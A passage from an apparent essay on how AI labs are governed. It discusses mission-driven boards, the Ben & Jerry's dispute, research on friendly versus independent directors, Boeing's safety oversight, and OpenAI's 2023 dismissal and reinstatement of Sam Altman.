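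Nobody in the example has a financial interest or does anything improper, so a rule against holding shares would change none of the numbers. A wider set of contacts would change them, as would giving somebody outside the trust a right to nominate. The percentages are invented, and real trustees can look beyond their friends, perhaps with a search firm. But they have to do so deliberately, and the effort needs the votes of trustees who may honestly believe that the best candidates are the ones whose work they know.

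### Fried's objection and the Ben & Jerry's case

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, worries instead that self-appointed overseers are too free. In a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, Fried warned investors that "mission" directors control both companies. These directors may own little or no stock, investors can't hold them to account, and their missions allow or even require them to sacrifice profit.

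Fried and Reiter (2026) make the full argument in a longer paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. A company can reward directors for raising profits because it can measure profits, but there is no agreed way to measure benefit to humanity. Self-appointed overseers therefore have neither a boss nor a reliable incentive, and Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Most critics expect such people to give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter add that overseers may also do too much, and in the worst case harm investors while setting back their own mission. They call this "double trouble", and their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

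Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to give Ben & Jerry's an 11-member board with nine independent directors. The nine would choose their own successors, and only they could remove one of the nine. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

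For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disagreements in private. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021 the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in territory Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

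Unilever had objected to the announcement. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor got involved and the two sides went to court. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the disputed territory. The directors had wanted to stop some of these sales but ended up making them harder to stop. Fried and Reiter add that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. A company of Unilever's size gains and loses billions for many reasons, so the board can't have caused the whole loss.

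Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back. They predict that few companies will choose such overseers again unless investors can remove them. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

The paper itself contains some of the best replies to its argument. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had overseers of this kind whom investors could not remove. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and Ben & Jerry's had 20 fairly quiet years. Fried and Reiter leave out Patagonia and Bosch because those companies have no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey because the missions of the bodies that control them fit well with profit. These exclusions make sense for a study of severe conflict, but they remove most of the companies where control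 by a mission-driven body has gone smoothly.

The case is also better evidence of overseers harming investors than of overseers defeating their own aims. The board's decision backfired because Unilever had enough control over the business to reverse it. A more powerful board might have cost Unilever even more money, but it could have carried out its policy. One could equally conclude that overseers need full authority over the decisions they are responsible for, the opposite of Fried's advice.

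Later events make it harder to say that nobody could remove these directors, and suggest that a board's right to choose its own successors protects it only as far as a court will enforce that right. Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. That December, Ben & Jerry's ousted Mittal and set term limits for the board, and most of the independent directors have since left. The board and the company's charitable foundation have sued Magnum for breach of contract, and the co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest, according to Fortune (2026). Three new independent directors joined in August, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). The other founder, Ben Cohen, was still campaigning against the owner in December, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the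 owner* (Brady, 2026).

The paper also uses "accountable" narrowly, to mean that investors can replace the overseers. But the arrangement exists to override investors' interests, so overseers who answer to investors would be little help to people whom a dangerous model might hurt. OpenAI's directors do answer, loosely, to two state attorneys general. Fried and Reiter accept that AI could be a major threat to humanity, and say they do not know whether society is better off with such overseers at OpenAI.

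They are more comfortable with Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the trustees' power. They call this a "kill switch" and acknowledge that it also makes the trustees less able to pursue their mission. Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fortune's article on the paper, emphasizes this drawback in its headline.

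## When closeness helps, and what is known about safety oversight

Most of the research on pay, dismissals and fraud suggests that directors should be strangers to the chief executive they oversee. The best argument against this is that chief executives tell friendly directors more. A director the chief executive trusts might hear about a failed safety test the same week, while one known for voting no might not hear until after the launch.

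### Why a tougher board can know less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) turned this argument into a mathematical model with four main assumptions. Chief executives like being in control, so they dislike a board that overrules them. They welcome advice, because it improves the company's results and leaves the decision with them. A board that knows more is better at both advising and overruling. The board depends on the chief executive for much of its information.

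The model covers one unusual decision, such as which new business to enter. The chief executive's favourite option differs somewhat from the best one for shareholders. Only the chief executive might know which set of options is worth investigating, and can tell the board or keep quiet. Directors have little time, so without this information they learn nothing useful. The board then chooses how hard to try to take over the decision. If it succeeds, it picks the option. Otherwise the chief executive picks, after hearing any advice the board can give.

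A more independent board, in this model, is one that finds it easier to confront the chief executive, so it tries harder to take over. Any board also tries harder once it is well informed. The chief executive can foresee both effects and shares the information only if:

Value of better advice ≥ extra chance of losing control × net cost of losing control

The cost is "net" because a chief executive who must lose control would at least prefer to lose it to a board that understands the decision.

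Suppose the chief executive gains 3 points from better advice and loses 10 points if they lose control. The board's toughness ranges from 0 to 1. The probability that the board overrules the chief executive is 20% times its toughness if it is uninformed and 60% times its toughness if it is informed. If the board's toughness is 0.5, sharing information raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 30%. This increase adds an expected loss of 2 points, which is less than the 3 points gained from better advice.

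| Board's toughness | Cost of sharing | Does the chief executive share? | Chance that the board overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | Yes | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | Yes | 30% |
| 0.75 | 3 | Yes, but only just | 45% |
| 1 | 4 | No | 20% |

The toughest board overrules the chief executive less than half as often as the board at 0.75, and it is guessing when it does. It also gives worse advice the rest of the time.

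This result depends on the toughest board having no other source of information. If it had a 75% chance of discovering the facts by itself, perhaps through its own staff, it would overrule the chief executive 50% of the time (75% × 60% + 25% × 20%), more often than any other board in the table. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude that making boards more independent is not enough to improve governance without also giving them better access to information.

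A friendly board is best for shareholders only when the chief executive minds losing control to a moderate degree, or when the board can learn almost nothing by itself. Chief executives who hardly mind losing control will share information even with a fully independent board. Those who mind very much would share it only with a board so friendly that shareholders do better with a fully independent one that learns what it can. A lab founder who has bargained hard to keep control may well mind this much, in which case having friends on the board would do little to make the founder more candid.

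Adams and Ferreira also considered using two separate boards, as Germany does, with one advising the chief executive in confidence and the other only monitoring. They found that the monitoring board should always be fully independent, because its toughness no longer discourages the chief executive from asking for advice. They suggest that the same reasoning may apply to audit committees. It may also apply to an AI lab's safety committee, whose main job is to check management's decisions. The model therefore supports having some friendly directors on a lab's main board more than it supports putting them on its safety committee.

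### Evidence that access and ties can help

If Adams and Ferreira are right about information, outside directors should be most useful at companies that outsiders can easily understand. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested this in *When are outside directors effective?*, using the reforms of 2002 and 2003, which forced some companies to appoint more outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where they could not.

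Duchin and colleagues judged how easy a company was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how much their profit forecasts differed and how wrong those forecasts turned out to be. In a 2007 draft, they estimated the effect of raising the share of outside directors by ten percentage points, roughly the increase the reforms caused at companies that had to change. Between 2000 and 2005, this raised Tobin's Q by about 19% at the companies that were easiest to understand and lowered it by about 31% at the hardest. There was no clear effect across all companies, which may be why earlier studies rarely found one.

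These effects are suspiciously large for about one extra outsider on a board of ten. Technology shares also crashed in those years. If the crash hurt companies with unpredictable profits, the draft's method could wrongly attribute some of that harm to their new directors. The measure also has little to do with technical knowledge, since analysts might forecast an AI lab's revenue accurately without knowing anything about how its next model will behave.

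Schmidt (2015), in *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions*, found that social ties between chief executives and directors helped buyers when the board's advice was valuable and hurt them when the chief executive needed watching. An earlier version, Schmidt's 2009 dissertation, covered 7,154 deals from 1994 to 2006. A chief executive and a director had a tie if they belonged to the same club or charity, sat on the same university's board, or took MBAs at the same school within a year of each other. The dissertation scored a company's need for advice as higher if its business was complex or its chief executive inexperienced, and its need for monitoring as higher if it had plenty of spare cash or its chief executive was hard to remove.

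Ties lowered the buyer's return around the announcement by 1.38 percentage points at companies with an above-median need for monitoring, and raised it by 1.91 points at those with an above-median need for advice. Both effects are large compared with the average return of 0.61%. However, the returns show only what investors expected of a deal. *The Effects of CEO-Board Interpersonal Networks on Cross-Border Merger Outcomes* (Bhuyan, García-Feijóo and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this limitation. It found that buyers with friendly boards also had better financial results after international mergers.

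Schmidt's dissertation found that social ties between chief executives and boards were unusually common both in deals that lost shareholders more than $1 billion and in deals that gained them more than $1 billion. Between 1998 and 2001, 31% of all the deals involved such a tie, compared with 64% of those with the large losses. Large companies can gain or lose such sums more easily and may have better-connected boards, but the pattern remained after Schmidt allowed for other differences between companies. A shareholder with many investments might accept more of both extremes, but a safety overseer probably should not, because a very successful product does not make up for a catastrophe.

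Survey evidence supports the claim that chief executives talk more to directors they know. *Collaboration in the boardroom* (Westphal, 1999) used answers from 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors, and concluded that social ties can improve a company's performance by making advice more frequent. But the data are people's own accounts of their relationships, and frequent conversations about strategy don't guarantee that the chief executive will mention a failed test.

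Monitoring also takes time that directors could spend on advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards gave chief executives less excess pay and gave poor results more weight when deciding whether to dismiss them. But their companies made worse acquisitions and had lower market values, especially where the business was complex.

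The most useful finding for AI oversight concerns directors' ties to executives below the chief executive. In *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Udi Hoitash and Anahit Mkrtchyan studied directors who had worked with one of these executives at a different firm, or who sat with one on another company's board. About 24% of companies had such a tie between 2001 and 2015. The boards of these companies were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance and less likely to approve acquisitions that lost shareholders a lot of money. When the tie was to the finance chief, the company was less likely to have to correct its accounts, particularly if the chief executive was powerful enough to put pressure on the finance chief.

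Hoitash and Mkrtchyan think these ties help directors check what the chief executive tells them. They also found that powerful chief executives were less likely to get directors with such ties, which suggests that some may resist them. But this finding also allows another explanation of the results, since a weak chief executive is easier to dismiss whoever is on the board. Still, the results are the opposite of what researchers usually find for ties to the chief executive, so whom a director knows seems to matter a great deal.

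### Whether the findings on pay and fraud apply to safety

An unsafe product may mainly hurt people who have no vote in the company, whereas overpaying a chief executive mainly costs shareholders money. A director with no ties to management may still approve something dangerous to the public if it is profitable enough. Independence from the chief executive therefore protects the public only when its interests roughly match those of shareholders.

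Banks are a good example because their failures also hurt people who own no shares in them. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis and did worse during it. In an earlier version of the paper, Minton and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors overall had lower market-based measures of risk. The experts may have understood the risks well and judged them worth taking for shareholders, since expertise helps an overseer see a danger but does not necessarily make the overseer cautious.

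German evidence points the other way. EconPol (2024) argues that members of a bank's supervisory board must understand its complex products, and notes that their competence varied greatly during the crisis. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum found in 2009 that German banks with less competent supervisory boards tended to lose more. Many of those boards oversaw state-owned banks and included politicians, so the German study may mostly show the harm ignorance does, while the American one shows what experts do when they work for shareholders. General conclusions are hard to draw, and *Boards of Banks* (2026) still describes knowledge of the subject as limited.

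A founder might also care more about safety than the investors do. Loyal directors could then protect the public by helping the founder resist commercial pressure. There is some evidence that chief executives' personal values affect safety. Claims Journal (2026) describes a study in which companies had safer workplaces if their chief executives had lived through disasters early in life. The relationship was stronger when the chief executive had more power relative to the board.

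But a powerful chief executive with little interest in safety would presumably have just as much influence. A founder may also become less cautious as competitors catch up, after the loyal directors are already in place. Friendly directors are therefore a poor safeguard even when the founder has a good record, unless they would be willing to oppose the founder later.

### Injuries, violations and recalls

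Formal independence may make workplaces safer. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) compares companies that the 2003 stock exchange rules required to make their boards independent with companies that did not have to change. Injury and illness rates fell by 9% at the companies that had to change, relative to the others, and the probability of breaking federal safety rules fell by 17%. These companies also spent more on safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it.

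The improvement occurred mainly at companies with many long-term investors who wanted employees treated well. It was also larger where lawsuits were more likely and press attention was greater. Guo and Wang infer that independent directors improve safety largely because shareholders want it and because a scandal would damage the directors' reputations. An AI lab's directors may have weaker reasons to act on dangers that investors don't care about or the public can't see.

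*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, presented at an accounting conference in 2022, studied the same wave of reforms and found the opposite. Injuries rose at companies whose boards became independent, and those companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. One possible reason is that outside directors cared more about short-term profits. The two studies may have covered companies with different kinds of investors, but the direction of the average effect is still uncertain.

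Evidence on directors appointed under the current chief executive fits the research on fraud better. Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, compared co-option (the appointment of such directors) at American companies with the penalties those companies received between 2001 and 2015. A typical increase in co-option was associated with 4.3% more misconduct, or about $323,000 in extra fines. The association was stronger where the board had more social ties to the chief executive, and it mostly involved environmental and workplace violations. Co-opted directors also attended fewer meetings and put fewer items on the agenda.

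Zaman and colleagues tested whether co-option was the cause by using the sudden deaths of chief executives, after which the directors already on the board no longer count as co-opted. The results still held. This is the closest research has come to linking social ties with harm to outsiders, though the effect is modest and the records don't include violations that regulators never discovered.

The make-up of a board may also affect how quickly a company acts on a dangerous product. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* covers 4,271 recalls by 92 medical product companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days, or 35%, sooner, according to IMD's *Dangerous products recalled faster when women are on the board*. One woman made no difference, but two or more did. The researchers controlled for formal independence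 but did not study friendships, so the results don't show whether the women were less close to management than the men. If the same holds for outsiders, a safety committee may need more than one.

These studies measure who sat on the board and what happened to workers or customers, but include little about what the directors did. The 2021 review *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, by Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, found a "total lack of research" on the basic mechanics of how boards affect workplace safety.

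### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's directors show that an independent board can fail to monitor safety. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused flight control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

Nearly all of Boeing's directors counted as independent under the stock exchange's rules. They included a retired admiral, a former United States trade representative and several current or former heads of large companies, but few had experience designing aircraft. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, making the same kind of claim as in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the case about contaminated ice cream.

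In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* to proceed. According to the complaint, which drew on Boeing's internal records, no board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss the subject regularly, and no procedure required managers to report on it. When managers did report on it, the news was mostly good. After the first crash, Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chairman and chief executive, invited the directors to a phone call that he described as optional. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so no trial tested the allegations.

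Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a tough board will be badly informed. Boeing's board was badly informed, but there is little sign that it was tough or that Muilenburg kept quiet because he feared it. The directors could have asked for regular safety reports but did not. Closer friendships with Muilenburg might not have helped, because he was the main source of the reassuring news. A contact lower in the company might have been more useful. Months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure and exhausted workers were endangering safety. He was warning about production, and investigators blamed the crashes mainly on other causes, but a board should hear warnings like his.

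Boeing made many of the changes governance specialists would recommend. In 2019 the board set up a permanent aerospace safety committee, separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and removed Muilenburg. It later appointed directors who between them had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, led General Electric's aircraft engine business and flown airliners. But it replaced Muilenburg with David Calhoun, a director since 2009 who had led the board's independent directors and had publicly defended Muilenburg weeks before the dismissal.

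In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-air, though nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to secure the panel were missing when the aircraft left the factory. The following month, experts appointed by the US Federal Aviation Administration reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff. They also found that some employees hesitated to raise concerns for fear of retaliation. Boeing might have had more accidents without the new committee, but qualified directors with a clear duty had not ensured that employees passed bad news upwards.

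### Experts from a small field

Many of the people who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities have worked at a frontier lab or in the small research community around the labs. OpenAI's overseers include Paul Christiano, who used to lead a research team there, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. A rule against overseers with past links to a lab or its researchers would exclude many of the people who best understand the work.

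Directors and trustees with close ties to the field can ask precise questions, recognise an evasive answer and call former colleagues to check a claim. But some may protect friends or their own job prospects, or may share a lab's mistaken assumptions and sincerely believe that a poor test is good enough.

Suppose a lab proposes 100 unsafe releases over many years. A former lab researcher on the safety committee notices the danger in 80 of them but objects to only 60% of those, or 48. A retired judge notices the danger in only 30 but objects to 90% of those, or 27. The researcher is the better overseer despite being more reluctant to object. Now suppose that outside testers, who have no obligations to the lab, write a clear report on each release, and that both members object at the same rates as before. The judge notices 70 of the dangers and objects to 63, while the researcher notices 90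 and objects to 54, so the judge becomes the better overseer.

Nobody has measured these percentages for real overseers, but the example shows why closeness is most valuable where independent information is scarce. If a lab gives its overseers no staff or outside testers of their own, insiders look indispensable partly because the lab has left everyone else unable to oversee it.

It also matters which people an expert knows. Hoitash and Mkrtchyan's results suggest that having an old colleague on the lab's testing team could help an overseer, while most research on chief executives suggests that an old friendship with the founder would hinder one. The two can be hard to separate at a lab whose founders are researchers, because someone who worked closely with the testing team may also have worked closely with the founders.

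Some of the knowledge that overseers need exists outside AI. People who have investigated air accidents, inspected nuclear plants or regulated medicines know how organisations persuade themselves to accept a risk, and they are less likely than AI researchers are to have friends at the labs. They would need help to understand a model's test results, but an AI researcher may need as much help to recognise when tired staff have stopped reporting problems.

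## What happened when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed four days later to take him back. They dismissed him before any disaster, whereas Boeing's directors kept their chief executive for nine months after the second 737 MAX crash. Four people voted for Altman's dismissal. Three of them were independent directors with no shares in OpenAI, and investors could not vote them out because they sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business. Most research on friendly boards examines whether directors will confront a chief executive at all, but OpenAI's directors confronted theirs and still failed to keep him out.

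### How nine directors became six

OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine members. Three left by the summer, and nobody replaced them.

| Director | Documented ties or conflicts | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | Director of Microsoft; partner in Greylock, a venture firm with AI investments; co-founder of Inflection AI, a rival start-up | Left in March, citing possible conflicts with Greylock's investments |
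| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Elon Musk's companies and mother of his twins | Left in March |
| Will Hurd | Former congressman; no comparable tie reported | Left in July, while running for president |
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive | Lost his job and seat; returned as chief executive only |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president | Lost his seat and resigned; returned as president only |
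| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, with equity; had officiated at Brockman's wedding | Voted for the dismissal, then changed sides; left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, which had a chatbot competing with ChatGPT and had joined the Y Combinator start-up programme when Altman ran it | Voted for the dismissal; kept his seat |
| Helen Toner | Former employee of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work | Voted for the dismissal; resigned |
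| Tasha McCauley | Former trustee of Effective Ventures, an effective altruism charity | Voted for the dismissal; resigned |

The board had openly debated Zilis's tie to Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018. She joined the board in 2020 and had twins with Musk in 2021, but kept secret that he was the father until the press found out in 2022. In WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman recalls that several directors wanted her to leave. He and Sutskever persuaded the board to keep her because she helped manage Musk's frustrations with OpenAI. Despite this tie, she approved the 2023 contract with Microsoft that Musk later attacked in court, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. She left the board as Musk was setting up xAI.

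Dismissing Altman took four votes on a board of six, and exactly four directors voted for it. A board of nine would have needed five. Sutskever had been considering the dismissal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. In a deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". This is unusually direct evidence that friendships on a board can protect a chief executive, though it shows only what Sutskever believed. Zilis considered Altman a friend but testified that she too had worried about his candour, so she might have voted either way.

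Toner and McCauley had few known ties to Altman but several to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and often treats AI as a leading danger. Both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, which also tied them to each other. Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head at the time, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers asked Sutskever about these links at his deposition. The links are too indirect to show that Toner favoured Anthropic, but they place her in a network with strong views about how an AI lab should behave.

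The founders also had complaints about the independent directors. Brockman testified that after Quora launched its chatbot, he wanted D'Angelo to leave the board or at least stay out of some decisions. He also supported removing Toner. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that covered criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, and Altman told her it worried him while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought the paper was close to inappropriate for a director, and he also supported her removal at one point.

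### From the vote to the reinstatement

The complaints against Altman came from his senior staff. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots and accounts of Altman's conduct, and he compiled them into a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman heard of the discussions, he would find a way to stop them.

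Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that the four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday, on a video call that did not include Brockman. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work, but it gave no examples. The Verge's Lopatto reported from the trial that Altman testified he had warned the directors on the call that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop.

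Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the most supportive, but he did not know which side had proposed it. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and knew its work, so there were reasons unrelated to friendship to call them. But staff who already distrusted the board were unlikely to welcome a takeover by a rival.

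By Sunday Murati wanted Altman back, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. She texted Altman that she was hoping Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". Nadella then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Nadella's offer unless the directors resigned. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

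The directors gave in on Tuesday 21 November. That day, Altman discussed who should oversee him by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, and the messages later became an exhibit in the trial. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. By evening Altman had proposed a board made up of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too risky. Altman was unhappy with the arrangement but willing to accept it, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers became the new board.

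Microsoft had no formal say in choosing the new directors. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore it. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people, according to The American Bazaar, and none of its preferred candidates joined at first, though Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had proposed, joined in March 2024. The old directors also won some concessions, since D'Angelo stayed on the board and Altman and Brockman returned to the company without their board seats. Even so, a chief executive whom the board had just dismissed for misleading it had proposed its new members and cleared the choices with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before Microsoft took its short-lived observer seat.

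### How investors, friends and staff applied pressure

Investing in OpenAI did not give anyone a vote on its directors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, could not remove any of them, and neither could venture investors such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, who also wanted Altman back. But the investors controlled things OpenAI needed. Microsoft supplied its computing power, and Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Some employees feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of equity, according to an account by the journalist Karen Hao summarised on Slashdot, though nobody knows how many signed the letter for that reason. Nadella testified that Microsoft, for its part, had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by relying on the lab for much of its core AI development.

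Personal networks mattered most in Sutskever's case. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brockman's wife, Anna, cried at OpenAI's offices as she pleaded with Sutskever to change his mind. He had officiated at the couple's wedding four years earlier. Altman could also reach Nadella at any hour, while the directors had not warned Microsoft of the dismissal. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) quotes Nadella's reaction, "Surprises are bad". Three days after the vote, Altman had Nadella as an ally, and the directors had no powerful ally of their own.

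The staff's threat to leave probably decided the matter, because a mass departure would have left the directors in charge of an almost empty laboratory. Such threats are usually hard to carry out, since hundreds of people would each have to find a new job. Microsoft had offered to hire them, so their threat depended on an investor's money. The letter also overstates the staff's loyalty to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

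Sutskever's explanation fits this account better than one based on money. He said in his deposition that he had not been worried that weekend about losing his shares. At the trial he said of OpenAI, "I didn't want it to be destroyed" (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). Murati still held the same view in June 2026, when she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

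### The WilmerHale review and the trial evidence

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to examine what had happened and hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and described their reasons accurately. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board kept Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat.

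Taylor and Summers had played no part in the dismissal, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But Altman had proposed both as directors, and they had joined the board because the decision they were reviewing was reversed. A Delaware court would make a special litigation committee prove its independence, as it did with the Stanford professors in *Oracle*, but nobody required Taylor and Summers to do so. OpenAI did not publish the report, as OODAloop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot judge how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

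*Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in 2026, made much of that evidence public. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She also said that Altman had given directors incomplete information about safety and had told them that the GPT-4 Turbo model did not need review by the safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

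This testimony is more consistent with WilmerHale's findings than it seems. The directors could have dismissed Altman for dishonesty and still drawn some of their examples from safety, because a board that cannot rely on the chief executive's reports cannot oversee safety. Murati, however, described her complaints as "completely management related".

The trial evidence also showed how little the directors had checked. Sutskever had relied on Murati for nearly all the screenshots in his memo and for his account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. He admitted that he had not known whether the model went through the safety review. The memo suggested other people the directors might talk to, but he knew of no attempt to contact them and had not spoken to several of them himself. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

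Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" in testimony and complained that the board had given him little justification (Quartz, 2026). At the time of the dismissal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, blamed a personal conflict. He told colleagues in an email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). That may well be true, and Toner had also recently clashed with Altman over her paper. But a grievance would not make the memo false, and the dismissal also needed the votes of D'Angelo and McCauley.

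### Independent judgement or isolation

Supporters of the old board can argue that it dismissed a chief executive when a board full of his friends and colleagues probably would not have. The way individuals behaved fits that argument. Sutskever, who owned shares and worked beside Altman and Brockman every day, changed sides within three days. Murati supplied evidence in private and then publicly led the campaign to bring Altman back. Toner and McCauley, who had no shares and no career at the company, held out until the settlement. But these are only four people, and the two insiders also supplied most of the case against Altman. The outsiders were willing to act, but they needed the chief executive's colleagues to tell them what was going on, which is consistent with Hoitash and Mkrtchyan's findings on directors' ties to other executives.

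Critics reply that the directors were too inexperienced and remote to use their power well. Nadella called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever, who had voted with them, agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He remembered seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. But Sutskever himself worked there full-time and had not expected the staff to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal, a misjudgement that is harder to attribute to distance.

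The directors acted hastily partly because a longer inquiry would have given Altman time to learn of it, and his allies already wanted Toner off the board. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why they failed to secure the support of Murati, who knew about the complaints because many were hers. According to Toner's testimony, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, while the directors thought her support would legitimize it. They announced her appointment anyway. If she had told the staff on Friday what she had told Sutskever, fewer of them might have signed the letter.

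The experts who assessed the new board wanted it to have more knowledge of AI and more experience of governance. One of them, the recruiter Patricia Lenkov, also urged the directors to "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman" to reassure employees (MacLellan, 2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*). This was sensible advice for calming a company in crisis, but it was at odds with monitoring Altman, and the directors were about to oversee an investigation into him.

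The case shows that independent judgement and the legal right to dismiss a chief executive are not enough to make a dismissal last. The directors could have refused to resign, since nobody had the votes to remove them. But Altman, Microsoft and the staff could together have moved most of the laboratory to a company the directors did not oversee. A single case can't establish how often independent directors succeed, or whether a better-prepared board would have won.

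## OpenAI's boards and safety committee since the 2025 restructuring

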